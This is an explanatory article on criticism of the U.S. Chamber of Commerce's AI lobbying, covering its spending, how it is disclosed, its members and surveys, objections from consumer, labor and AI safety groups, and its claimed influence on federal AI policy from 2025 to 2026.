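# Criticism of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's AI lobbying and its influence

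## What does the Chamber want on AI, and how much does it spend on lobbying?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is a private association of American businesses, based in Washington, D.C., and is not part of the government. More than 700 delegates founded it in April 1912 with the encouragement of President William Howard Taft, who wanted a single body to represent business. It is tax-exempt under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code, which covers business leagues. The Chamber lobbies on nearly every issue that affects companies, including tariffs, immigration and now artificial intelligence. It argues for light AI rules aimed at risky uses, and for one federal standard in place of state laws. Consumer groups, unions and AI safety advocates object that this agenda mostly protects large technology companies, and that the Chamber's size gives it too much influence.

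The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) calls itself "the world's largest business organization" and counts small firms, local chambers, industry associations and large corporations among its members. Who pays for its work is disputed. State chambers of commerce are separate organizations. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce, for instance, has its own chief executive, and the Colorado Chamber speaks only for itself. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, is also separate.

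The Chamber Technology Engagement Center, or C_TEC, handles most of the Chamber's AI policy work. According to its web page, *Chamber Technology Engagement Center*, its mission is to promote the role of technology in the economy and advocate for "rational policy solutions", with the backing of the Chamber's brand.

### The Chamber's position on AI

*2026 Chamber Technology Priorities*, a two-page document from March 2026, asks Congress to stop states from "enacting sweeping AI laws that impact other states". Displacing state laws with a federal law on the same subject is called preemption. For harms such as fraud, the Chamber would rely on existing law and voluntary standards. Where those leave gaps, it wants Congress to legislate according to risk. Its example is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 federal law against publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated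 images. That law addresses one well-defined harm, which suggests the Chamber has narrow regulation in mind. The document also blames Colorado and California for a "patchwork" of differing state laws, which it says could cost over $50 billion in GDP and a quarter of a million jobs, but it does not show how those figures were calculated.

The Chamber gave a more detailed statement that October, after the New York City Council held a hearing on ten AI bills. In the Chamber's written testimony, Jeff Tomkowitz (2026), a senior director at C_TEC, argued that the bills defined terms such as "AI model" and "chatbot" so broadly that they could cover customer service tools and ordinary office software. He said the Council should regulate only "clearly defined high-risk uses". He also objected that several bills would make companies comply with standards that nobody had written yet, and asked that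 enforcement wait until the standards existed.

Tomkowitz objected most sharply to the package's enforcement provisions. They combined civil penalties, possible criminal penalties, rewards for whistleblowers and private rights of action, which let individuals, not only officials, sue over a violation. He warned that these would overlap and encourage speculative lawsuits. One bill would require a third party to validate an AI system before anyone could sell or deploy it. The Chamber wanted to require risk assessment and documentation instead, and only for high-risk applications.

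In the same testimony, Tomkowitz did support emergency planning by the city and protections for employees and contractors who report public safety concerns in good faith. He also backed transparency about AI incidents, provided that companies had time to verify the facts, and action against deceptive deepfakes if the rules were narrow enough.

In arguing against a patchwork of AI laws, the Chamber in effect wants the city to look to the state, the state to leave the matter to Congress, and Congress to do fairly little. Tomkowitz told the city that New York State had recently enacted the RAISE Act, a law on the most advanced AI models, and that the Council should therefore consider whether it needed its own bills. Seven months earlier, the Chamber had asked Congress to stop states from passing sweeping AI laws, while warning Congress against "top-down, one-size-fits-all regulations". There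 is a reasonable case for each position, since a company that sells one chatbot nationwide does face real costs if every jurisdiction defines "chatbot" differently. Together, though, these positions leave new rules mainly for uses classed as high-risk, and Tomkowitz did not propose a definition of high-risk.

### What a lobbying filing reveals

Organizations that lobby the federal government must file quarterly reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. The Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House receive the reports and set out the rules in their *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025). An organization with lobbyists on its staff must register once its lobbying costs exceed $16,000 in a quarter. An employee counts as a lobbyist after contacting covered officials more than once and spending at least 20 percent of their working time on lobbying over three months.

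Each report lists the general issue areas, the specific issues and bill numbers, the parts of government contacted, and the in-house lobbyists active in each area. It also gives a good-faith estimate of total lobbying expenses for the quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000. Because the report doesn't divide this total among issues, it doesn't show how much the Chamber spends on AI lobbying. The Chamber's filing for the third quarter of 2025 covered more than two dozen issue areas, according to the legislative data service Legis1, with bills on taxes, the power grid, immigration, generic drugs and duties on Canadian goods.

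### How much the Chamber spends, and where it ranks

The Chamber spent $71.2 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than any other organization, according to Legis1. The National Association of Realtors, which represents real estate agents, came second at $55.3 million. Legis1 reports that the Chamber spent $19.34 million in the first quarter, and The Fulcrum, citing data from the research group OpenSecrets, reports $19.8 million for the second. The third-quarter filing shows $13.65 million. Those three quarters total almost $53 million, close to what the Realtors spent in the whole year.

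In June 2026, Bloomberg Government's *US Chamber Reveals $100 Million to Boost Policy, Courts Agenda* (2026), which reported an anonymous $100 million gift to the Chamber, called the Chamber the country's biggest-spending lobbying group. That was true for 2025, but in 2024 the National Association of Realtors spent over $86 million and the Chamber $76.2 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal lobbying hit record $4.4 billion in 2024*. After the 2024 figures came in, Hilary Braseth of OpenSecrets wrote that the Chamber had been the top spender since 2015, with more than $746 million in all.

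Some tables still put the Realtors first because they misclassify the Chamber. One at Congress.wiki ranks the Realtors first among lobbying clients but lists the Chamber among lobbying firms, alongside law firms such as Holland & Knight, with a total of $14,000. A database can easily make this mistake because the Chamber employs its own lobbyists and reports on its own behalf.

The Chamber's lobbying total also depends on whether its affiliates are counted. *Client Profile*, a breakdown of the Chamber's lobbying in 2018, gives $64.1 million for the Chamber alone and $94.8 million with its subsidiaries. Nearly all the difference came from the Institute for Legal Reform, which works on litigation. C_TEC accounted for $160,000, which cannot be the full cost of the Chamber's technology lobbying if other Chamber staff worked on it too.

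The $71.2 million may also include more than federal lobbying, because the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House allow several accounting methods. Method A uses the Lobbying Disclosure Act's definitions and excludes the cost of placing advertisements that urge citizens to contact their representatives. Trade associations may instead choose Method C, which follows section 162(e) of the tax code. That section covers attempts to influence state legislation, participation in election campaigns, and "grassroots" appeals to the public, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Tax Corner* (2008). A filer that uses Method C may not subtract state or grassroots spending from its total.

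Roll Call's *U.S. Chamber Spending on Lobbying Continues at Rapid Clip* (2012) noted that the Chamber, unlike many filers, counted all election-related spending in its lobbying total, along with grassroots work and voter education. This made a large difference to the total, which Roll Call's *Chamber of Commerce Spends Over $4 Million a Month on Lobbying* (2013) showed falling from $29.5 million in the quarter of the 2012 election to $10.1 million in the next. The drop after the 2024 election was much smaller, from $22.4 million to $19.3 million, so election spending may now make up less of the total. Rankings like Legis1's do not show which method each organization used, so comparing the Chamber with a company that uses Method A could overstate the Chamber's rank.

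Excluding state and grassroots money would bring the Chamber's 2025 total down to that of Meta, the biggest technology spender, only if such money made up well over half of it, which seems unlikely. The Chamber's lead over the Realtors is less secure. It would disappear if state and grassroots money made up a little more than a fifth of the Chamber's total, assuming the Realtors' total includes none.

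The Chamber lobbies states on AI. VPAP's *Lobbyists Employed* shows that Jordan Crenshaw, the senior vice president who leads C_TEC, registered as a lobbyist in Virginia in December 2025 for technology issues, privacy, artificial intelligence and data centers.

### The Chamber beside the technology companies

In the third quarter of 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million on federal lobbying, Amazon $4.4 million and Microsoft $2 million, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The Chamber spent $13.65 million, more than the three combined, in a quarter that was quiet by its standards.

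The AI developers spend far less on lobbying than the Chamber. In the first quarter of 2025, OpenAI spent $560,000 and Anthropic $360,000, against the Chamber's $19.34 million, according to Jacqueline Munis's *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (2026). By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's spending had risen to $1.97 million and OpenAI's to $1.2 million, according to *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), by the political reform group Issue One. In the same quarter, Meta spent nearly $6 million and Microsoft about $3 million.

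Issue One also added up the spending of a larger group of technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations, excluding Amazon. In the first half of 2025, the group spent $38 million and the Chamber spent about $39 million.

Such comparisons are imperfect because the Chamber's and Meta's totals each cover lobbying on every issue, not just AI, and the Chamber lobbies on a much wider range of issues. The totals also overlap, since a company that lobbies and pays dues to the Chamber must include in its own report the share of those dues that the Chamber spends on lobbying. Adding the Chamber's total to those of its members therefore counts some dollars twice.

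### Counting AI lobbyists

Lobbying dollars cannot be divided by issue, so Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that opposes blanket preemption of state AI laws, counted lobbyists instead. For *Generative Influence*, Mike Tanglis and Eileen O'Grady (2026) searched the House's lobbying records from 2020 through 2025 for artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centers and a few related terms such as "facial recognition". They counted anyone whose filings contained at least one match in a year as an AI lobbyist for that year. About 90 percent of the lobbyists counted for 2025 had filings that matched on artificial intelligence itself.

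By one count, there were 3,570 AI lobbyists in 2025, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332, or 11 percent, in 2022. The Chamber had the most of any organization, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

In the study's best-known figure, Tanglis and O'Grady write that corporations and their trade groups had 82 percent of AI lobbyists, but this is a share of lobbyist-client pairings, not of people. A lobbyist with five clients counts five times. Of 6,110 such pairings, 5,016 were corporate, and the other 1,094 involved unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients. Counting pairings is a sound way to measure how much hiring goes on, and the imbalance is real.

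Tanglis and O'Grady acknowledge that the AI lobbyists they count also work on many other issues, and that a keyword search misses some lobbying, such as work on data centers that a filer describes only as "energy infrastructure". For the Chamber, overcounting is the bigger risk. Filings list lobbyists by general issue area, and AI doesn't have its own, so filers mention it in the description of a broader one. A single mention in a long list of bills can therefore cause everyone listed under that area to be counted as an AI lobbyist, including people who never discussed AI.

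The Chamber's figure of 91 looks different when compared with the size of its staff. All figures in the table are for 2025. The last column comes from Tanglis and O'Grady, and the others come from Legis1.

| Organization | Federal lobbying | In-house lobbyists | Outside firms | AI lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Chamber | $71.2 million | 95 | 6 | 91 |
| Meta | $30.0 million | 13 | 22 | 55 |
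| Amazon | $18.8 million | 33 | 6 | 48 |
| Microsoft | $12.9 million | 13 | 19 | 63 |

The figure of 95 fits the Chamber's own third-quarter filing, which listed 87 in-house lobbyists. If the 91 are mostly employees, then almost the whole lobbying staff, including tax and trade specialists, counts as working on AI. The Washington Examiner counted almost 150 lobbyists for 2024, which would make the share closer to three fifths. Either way, 91 is a better guide to how many lobbyists the Chamber has than to how many spend their days on AI. Microsoft, by contrast, has only 13 lobbyists of its own, so around 50 of its 63 must come from outside firms, where they may serve other clients as well.

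One estimate of spending on AI lobbying covers little of the Chamber's. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reported that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most. That analysis uses lobbying firms' quarterly earnings, but the Chamber does most of its lobbying with its own employees. One of its outside firms, Cornerstone Government Affairs, reported just $140,000 from the Chamber over the last three quarters of 2025, for work on all the Chamber's priorities.

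## Whom does the Chamber speak for, and what do its critics object to?

Large technology companies have much to gain from light AI rules, so it matters how much of the Chamber's money comes from them. As a business league, the Chamber does not have to publish its donors' names or what each member pays, so the best evidence comes from members that choose to disclose their dues.

Microsoft publishes a yearly list of the trade associations it pays. In *Trade Association (501c6) Memberships FY24*, the Chamber is the only group in the top payment band, $500,000 to $999,999. Of that money, $283,500 went to "non-deductible expenses", which are lobbying and political contributions, according to Microsoft's *Guiding Participation in Public Policy Process*. This is a large sum for one member, but less than half of one percent of the $76.2 million the Chamber spent on federal lobbying in 2024.

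The payments began before the AI debate. Microsoft's *Trade Association (501c6) Memberships FY14* lists the Chamber in the same band, with $255,000 going to non-deductible expenses. Microsoft's *Trade Association (501c6) Memberships FY21* lists it in the $100,000 to $499,000 band, with $35,000 going to those expenses. The rise since then coincides with the boom in generative AI, but it only returned Microsoft's payments to roughly their level of a decade earlier.

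Amazon discloses less. It belongs to the Chamber, according to both a shareholder proposal published by the investor coalition ICCR and InfluenceMap, which tracks companies' climate lobbying. According to the proposal, Amazon named 656 groups that it had supported with $10,000 or more in 2023, but did not disclose how much it paid them. In its *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* (2025), Amazon acknowledged that many of the groups it funds lobby indirectly on its behalf, but that it "may not agree with all the positions" they take.

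Dues are also an imperfect guide to influence. A technology company with staff who know the subject and a stronger reason to take part may have more say over the Chamber's AI positions than a bank that pays the same. There is no public record of what each member pays, so outsiders cannot work out what share of the Chamber's income comes from technology companies, or whether a few of them could change its position by threatening to leave.

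The Chamber has also not named the donor of the largest gift in its history. In June 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) announced that an individual, a longtime member who asked to remain anonymous, had given it $100 million. The money will endow the "New Fight for Free Enterprise", a campaign that combines public messaging, lawsuits against regulations, and work with more than 1,500 state and local partners against policies the Chamber considers anti-business. The donor ruled out using the money for elections or general operating costs.

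The announcement did not earmark any of the gift for AI, and the donor was a person, not a company. The money could still help the Chamber fight AI laws through lawsuits and state campaigns. As long as the donor's name is secret, outsiders cannot check whether he or she has a stake in AI companies.

### The Chamber's case that it speaks for small business

The Chamber replies that it represents companies of every size, and that differing state laws hurt small firms most. It can point to a June 9, 2025 letter to the Senate's leaders supporting the state moratorium, a proposal to bar states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025). Five other national associations and about 180 state and local groups signed the letter with the Chamber. The national signers included the Meat Institute, the Independent Petroleum Association of America and the National Association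 of Wholesaler-Distributors. Nearly all the others were chambers of commerce, from Greater Boston to Keokuk, Iowa, and no AI developer signed.

The letter's backers include meatpackers and oil producers, so it is decent evidence that opposition to state AI laws extends well beyond the technology industry. It is weaker evidence of what small-business owners think. A local chamber's staff may sign a letter without polling the members, and some of those members are large companies. Microsoft, for example, lists the Bellevue Chamber of Commerce, near its headquarters, among the groups it belongs to. The letter also relied on a figure from Salesforce, which sells AI software, that 91 percent of small and medium businesses using AI expect it to raise their revenue.

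In October 2026, owners from the Chamber's Small Business Council visited Congress to ask for a national framework, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Small Businesses Take AI Wins to Capitol Hill* (2026). Traci Tapani, co-president of Wyoming Machine, described using AI to turn a scan of an old paper shipping document into a spreadsheet in about a minute, a job that would have taken her an hour. These owners came with the Chamber, so they are not a random sample, but they clearly have their own interest in cheap, capable software.

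### What the surveys asked

For a broader picture, the Chamber relies on an annual survey. C_TEC commissioned the 2025 edition, *Empowering Small Business*, for which the polling firm Teneo Research surveyed online 3,870 firms with fewer than 250 employees in June 2025. The Chamber has since made heavy use of two of the survey's findings, that 65 percent of small businesses worry about a patchwork of state laws and that 77 percent of those using AI would suffer from limits on it.

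The 65 percent agreed with a statement that they were worried about higher compliance and legal costs from following other states' differing laws on "privacy, AI, and technology". Because the statement covers three subjects, the figure doesn't show how many owners had AI in mind. The Chamber has described the figure differently depending on the subject it was discussing. The survey report's recommendations present it as a worry about privacy laws and call for a national privacy law. In an article that November, Crenshaw and Richards (2025) presented it as a worry about "conflicting AI laws". Durbin (2026), in *Marty Durbin Written Testimony*, a Chamber statement to a House subcommittee, used it more carefully, for privacy and AI laws together. The wording probably also inflates the number, since people tend to agree with a statement of worry when they are asked only whether they agree or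 disagree.

In *Defining the Future of Business*, a review of its work in 2025, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce took credit for a report "proving patchwork AI regulations would negatively impact 77% of small businesses" that use AI. Teneo didn't ask those businesses about a patchwork of regulations. It asked whether limiting their access to AI would slow their growth, hurt their bottom line and so on. Owners who rely on a tool will naturally say that losing it would hurt, but a law that makes a company tell customers about its software doesn't limit anyone's access to AI. AI users were also only 58 percent of the sample, so 77 percent of them is about 45 percent of all the firms surveyed.

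The survey contains better evidence for the Chamber than either number. Teneo described the kinds of rules that states were considering, such as disclosing AI use to customers, assessing risks and having people oversee important decisions, and asked how they would affect the firm's use of AI. Owners could choose several answers:

- 33 percent said AI would become more expensive.
- 29 percent would use fewer types of AI platforms.
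- 28 percent would use AI for fewer tasks.
- 21 percent would be less likely to use it.
- 6 percent chose none of these.

Crenshaw and Richards wrote that a third of owners would scale down their AI use, apparently taking the figure for higher costs. This probably understated the Chamber's case, because the share who chose fewer platforms, fewer tasks or both is probably 40 percent or more. The answers add up to only 117 percent, so few owners can have chosen both.

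If owners are right about this, the rules would burden them. But they were reacting to the content of the rules, and a federal law with the same content would burden them just as much. Their answers are therefore better evidence for lighter rules than for preemption, and they don't show whether owners would accept having no AI-specific rules until Congress acts.

It is also unclear how typical these firms are. The report's short methods note gives no margin of error and mentions no weighting to match the country's small businesses. Some 82 percent of the AI users said they had added staff over the past year, and 37 percent of all firms used a cryptocurrency or stablecoin platform. Both figures look high for a country with so many restaurants, builders and shops, which suggests the survey reached unusually fast-growing and technology-minded firms.

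The June 2025 coalition letter overstated a finding from an earlier edition in a similar way. The signers wrote that 25 percent of small-business owners were not using AI because of legal or compliance concerns. Teneo asks that question only of firms that don't use AI, which made up about 60 percent of the 2024 sample, so the share of all small firms would be about 15 percent.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2026), published in October, found that six in ten firms worried about a patchwork of privacy and AI laws. That was slightly fewer than the year before, although AI use had risen to 66 percent. Inflation was the biggest challenge for small businesses. Among AI users, 78 percent said that limiting access would slow their growth. The Chamber's press release, *The Chamber’s Free Enterprise Opportunity Tour Rolls into Detroit* (2026), applied that figure to small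 businesses in general.

### Where interests diverge

Small firms and technology companies both want AI tools to be cheap and easy to sell, but their interests diverge when a tool fails. A shop that buys faulty software wants the maker to pay for the damage, which the maker would rather avoid. In the 2025 survey, 63 percent of the AI users relied mostly or entirely on tools that other companies had built. In the survey report, the Chamber asks for "adequate direct protections for small businesses" in AI law but does not specify them.

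The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is more specific about matters that concern large platforms. In the same report, it recommends keeping Section 230, the law that generally shields online services from liability for what their users post, and opposes competition laws that single out technology companies. Small-business owners may well agree, but Teneo's survey isn't evidence that they do, because its policy questions were about state laws, data, advertising and AI. These recommendations are better evidence than Microsoft's dues for critics who suspect that the Chamber uses small business to defend large technology companies.

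The Chamber does not adopt every AI company's views. Durbin praised a bill to promote open-source AI models, which anyone can download and adapt, and which compete with the paid services of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against the state moratorium in *The New York Times* in the same month that the Chamber's coalition endorsed it. Still, these examples do not rule out strong influence by the Chamber's largest technology members, because a position can suit Microsoft and Amazon without suiting Anthropic.

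### Consumer groups: who gets heard

Public Citizen criticizes the Chamber by name. *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*, the press release for its lobbying study, ranks the Chamber first in number of AI lobbyists and reports that 91 of the top 100 lobbying organizations are corporations or their trade associations. In the release, Tanglis said AI rules should reflect "the public interest, not the influence of corporate lobbyists".

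This objection applies even if no one lies or buys votes. Congressional staff have little time and have to learn about AI from whoever comes to see them. If most visitors represent companies, staff will hear about the costs of a rule in detail, with a machine shop as an example, and much less about the people a faulty system could harm.

Public Citizen also wants Congress to reject blanket preemption and to give regulators more staff and technical skill. Existing laws, which the Chamber prefers, protect few people if nobody has the time or knowledge to enforce them. J.B. Branch, a lawyer at Public Citizen, said of a draft federal AI bill that without federal workers to enforce it, "it's just words on paper", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

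The Chamber answers that AI rules now affect every kind of business, and Public Citizen's figures partly support this. Software and services companies account for only 30 percent of AI lobbyists, and the rest work for health care, finance, manufacturing, defense and other industries. The Chamber therefore has good reason to take an interest in AI, but lobbying by a wide range of businesses doesn't give consumers a larger voice.

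The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, has raised the separate problem of companies lobbying under other names. Its 2023 dossier *Amazon* describes the Connected Commerce Council, whose only financial supporters in 2022 were Google and Amazon. According to the dossier, the council wrote letters to regulators and got small-business owners to sign them without telling the owners who funded the council. This is not an accusation against the Chamber, which has a far broader membership, but such episodes help explain why critics distrust technology lobbying in the name of small business.

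### Labor: software that hires and manages

In June 2026, two union presidents, Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Sara Nelson of the Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, gave a "hard no" to the Great American AI Act, the draft bill that Branch had criticized. Both unions belong to the AFL-CIO, the main American labor federation. The Washington Examiner quoted them as calling the bill "a giveaway to the AI industry" at workers' expense, but they did not name the Chamber.

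The draft would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, but not their use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On that reading, state rules on hiring software would stay in force. The moratorium the Chamber supported in 2025 covered AI-specific rules in general, so it threatened such protections more directly than the bill the unions attacked.

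The case for rules on automated hiring and management is largely that people don't know how software is judging them. A rejected applicant seldom knows that software gave her a low rank, let alone why, so she can hardly use anti-discrimination law. An employee whose schedule or performance score comes from an algorithm has much the same problem. Rules that require notice, testing or review by a person would give both something to act on.

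The Chamber's side has evidence that small firms use AI in this area. Ipsos surveyed 750 small-business owners and operators for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation in May and June 2026. According to TechInformed's *Small businesses report AI-related changes to roles and workload*, 65 percent of those using AI said it had affected hiring and personnel decisions, and 70 percent said it had affected their expectations of employees' performance. An effect on hiring may mean only that a firm put off filling a job. But Michael Canty, whose company Alloy Precision Technologies took part in the October visit to Congress, said the company's human resources department uses AI in recruitment.

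The Chamber mostly responds by talking about jobs. In its 2026 survey, 25 percent of small businesses said AI was creating permanent jobs at their firm, and 6 percent said it was letting them cut staff. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* (2026) reports that most workers who use AI at small firms use it to get more done. These findings help counter predictions of mass layoffs, but they cover only small businesses, and by the Chamber's own account half of private-sector employees work for larger employers. The findings also do not address how employers use software to select and manage people.

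The Chamber accepts in principle that hiring may need special rules, but it has opposed two prominent attempts to write them. Durbin argued that anti-discrimination law already covers harms involving AI, and he listed employment among the "more consequential decisions" that call for different treatment from routine business analytics. Crenshaw and Richards called the requirements of Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination "highly subjective" and objected to California rules that let people opt out of some automated decisions.

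### AI safety groups: what happens before federal rules exist

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group led by former congressman Brad Carson, fears that the FRONTIER Act, a revised version of the Great American AI Act, would remove state safeguards before federal ones are working. The bill relies on private organizations to check developers' safety work. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson said that a market of such organizations would take years to set up, while the preemption of state laws would start at once and never expire. In the meantime, developers would face neither state rules on catastrophic risk nor the outside checks meant to replace them.

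Carson had earlier complained that the draft turned a state floor into a federal ceiling. When Congress sets a floor, states may pass stricter rules, whereas a ceiling prohibits them from doing so. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

Neither mentioned the Chamber in these statements, but their objection fits its 2025 position better than the bills they were discussing, which at least contain federal safety requirements. The coalition letter asked the Senate to suspend state and local AI rules for ten years, to give Congress time to consider new ones and adopt them "as necessary". State rules would have been suspended before Congress adopted new federal ones, which it might never have done.

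The Chamber has since emphasized federal legislation more. In the Chamber's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Efforts to Address Patchwork State AI Regulations* (2025), Crenshaw praised President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws but said it was also essential for Congress to establish a federal framework. Crenshaw and Richards wrote that states should keep enforcing their consumer protection, privacy and discrimination laws. They also argued that a company operating nationwide effectively has to follow the strictest state's rules. A federal floor would not solve that problem, because any state could still set stricter rules.

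Whether existing law is enough depends on the harm. If a company uses AI to deceive its customers, consumer protection law offers a remedy afterwards. AI safety groups worry about disasters, where such a remedy is of little use. The Great American AI Act, for instance, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Durbin wants lawmakers to consider targeted safeguards when "novel harms arise" that current law does not cover. Taken literally, that means waiting for the kind of disaster these groups want to prevent.

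## Has the Chamber changed federal AI policy?

The Chamber has taken credit for two federal decisions on AI and praised several others. Whether it changed any of them depends on what counts as influence.

### What would count as influence

The Chamber's activity is easy to document because it publishes its letters and reports its lobbying. Its access is also fairly easy to document because Congress publishes the testimony it hears. Federal officials have sometimes done what the Chamber wanted, but it is hard to show that they would have decided differently if the Chamber had not asked.

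Getting a policy it wanted doesn't prove that the Chamber changed federal AI policy, because other groups usually asked for the same thing and the officials may have agreed all along. When the president and a dozen trade associations all want one national AI standard, the president's call for one is weak evidence of any single association's power. Better evidence would be a policy that only the Chamber had proposed, or an official who changed position after hearing from it. Both the Chamber and its critics have a motive to credit it with policies it may not have caused. The Chamber has to show its members that their dues achieve something, and its critics want to show that business has too much power.

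Federal agencies often invite public comments before they write a rule or a plan. These comments offer one way to study influence because they record what each group told the agency. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 comments from 40 AI-related dockets, the files that agencies keep on a proposed rule or a request for information. They excluded comments shorter than two pages and near-identical ones from mass campaigns. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared types of commenter, holding comment length constant.

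Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organization, and only individuals cited fewer. Universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. This counts against one theory of regulatory capture, in which an industry turns public rules to its own benefit by overwhelming regulators with technical information. However, the Chamber would probably count as a trade association, and trade associations cited about two thirds more sources than businesses did and more than three times as many legal sources. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with companies relying on informal sources and associations arguing from laws and government documents.

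This evidence does not show whose views prevailed, because the researchers counted citations without measuring their effect on regulators, and many of the dockets had not yet produced a regulation to compare with the comments. A regulator may ignore a heavily footnoted comment and act on a phone call. The earlier research they review is mixed. Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love, who studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, found that about two thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text, so an agency may quote the Chamber without doing anything it asked.

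### The state moratorium

In its review of 2025, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce says it "pursued and won House passage" of the state moratorium. The House passed the moratorium on May 22, 2025, as one provision of a large budget bill, so the vote is a poor measure of how many members wanted it.

The idea also had powerful supporters in Congress. When a House committee took up the moratorium on May 13, Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had already announced plans for an AI proposal modeled on a ten-year ban on internet taxes from 1998, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025). The Chamber's own agenda for the year was milder. In *CTEC 2025 Technology Priorities*, the Chamber asked for funding to enforce existing laws before adding that Congress "can also preempt state laws".

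The Chamber had access to the committee that wrote the moratorium. Sean Heather, a Chamber senior vice president, testified before a subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee the day before the House vote. However, the hearing was about the European Union's AI Act. Heather's *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership* (2025) warned that states such as Colorado were copying European rules and could fragment the American market, but it did not ask for a moratorium.

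The Chamber's main public arguments for the moratorium came after the House voted. On June 6, Michael Richards, then C_TEC's executive director of policy, argued that the pause would give Congress "breathing room" to write a federal framework (Richards (2025)). The coalition letter to the Senate followed on June 9, and MLex's *US Chamber of Commerce backs plan for 10-year state AI law moratorium* (2025) reported the Chamber's support as news that day. This timing leaves outsiders with little evidence besides the Chamber's word that its lobbying won the House vote. The claim could still be true, since much lobbying is private and the Chamber may well have pressed House members in May.

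The Senate was a better test because the Chamber campaigned openly there. The moratorium first had to satisfy the Byrd rule, which keeps provisions without a real effect on the budget out of bills the Senate can pass by simple majority. The House had attached the moratorium to $500 million for modernizing government systems with AI. Cruz instead made states' access to a federal broadband program (BEAD) depend on their compliance, according to Americans for Tax Reform's *ATR Backs Senate Commerce's A.I. Moratorium*. That change got the moratorium past the Senate parliamentarian.

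Opponents were lobbying too. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a June 25 letter from civil rights and consumer groups, urged senators to reject both the House's version of the moratorium and the revised one. On June 30, Neil Bradley, the Chamber's chief policy officer, made a last public case for the moratorium, calling it a "national learning period" and denying that it was a ban (Bradley (2025)). The next day the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

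That margin exaggerates the opposition, since nearly all of the moratorium's supporters must have given up on it before the vote. The vote was still a clear defeat for the Chamber in the fight where its effort was most visible.

### The AI Action Plan

The Chamber also claims credit for part of the AI Action Plan, which the White House published three weeks later, on July 23, 2025. In the same review of the year, the Chamber says it "successfully advocated" for federal funding decisions to take state AI rules into account.

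The plan does include such a link, though it is much weaker than the moratorium. The plan, as reproduced in AGORA's database of AI policy documents (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), tells agencies with discretionary AI funds to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and to limit funding if the state's rules might make the money less effective. It also says that the federal government should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws", but it doesn't define which laws are "prudent" and which are "burdensome".

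The Chamber had sent the White House its advice on March 14, and the public summary (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025) makes the Chamber's usual case for light, risk-based rules. The summary does not mention tying federal money to state AI laws, and neither do C_TEC's priorities for 2025. The Chamber's claim would be stronger if the full letter made that request, but the White House could have found the idea elsewhere. Cruz had put a broadband funding condition into the Senate's moratorium in early June, seven weeks before the plan came out. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking Trump's AI Action Plan* calls the funding link a "soft moratorium", a remnant of the proposal that had just failed in Congress.

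The Chamber was also one of many commenters on the plan. The government received more than 8,700 comments, according to IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI action plan*, and several companies and industry groups asked for federal legislation rather than a patchwork of state laws.

The Chamber claimed a larger role for itself as the year went on. On August 1, Richards (2025) wrote that many of the "core principles" in its March submission were reflected in the plan, and listed the funding link among the plan's measures. That description is fair, because the plan favors light regulation. By the end of December, the Chamber was taking credit for the funding link, a much more specific claim. Public Citizen's *Congress Must Reject Deregulation and Pass Enforceable Federal Protections* describes the plan as "flirting with back-door preemption" and putting corporate interests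 first. The plan did suit many companies, but this does not show which of them, if any, got the link included.

Officials most likely adapted the link from the moratorium fight. The Chamber may have helped by continuing to promote the moratorium's goal after the Senate vote, but Cruz and the White House promoted it then too.

### The December 2025 order and the March 2026 framework

In October 2025 the Chamber answered another White House request for comments, on federal rules that hinder AI. Richards (2025) wrote that the Chamber strongly favored "a federal strategy which preempts states", with an exception for insurance, which states have long regulated. Richards supported this position by quoting President Trump, who had already said publicly that the country needed "a single federal standard".

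On December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the department later took part in a lawsuit over Colorado's. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving broadband program money not needed for building networks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) praised the order the same day.

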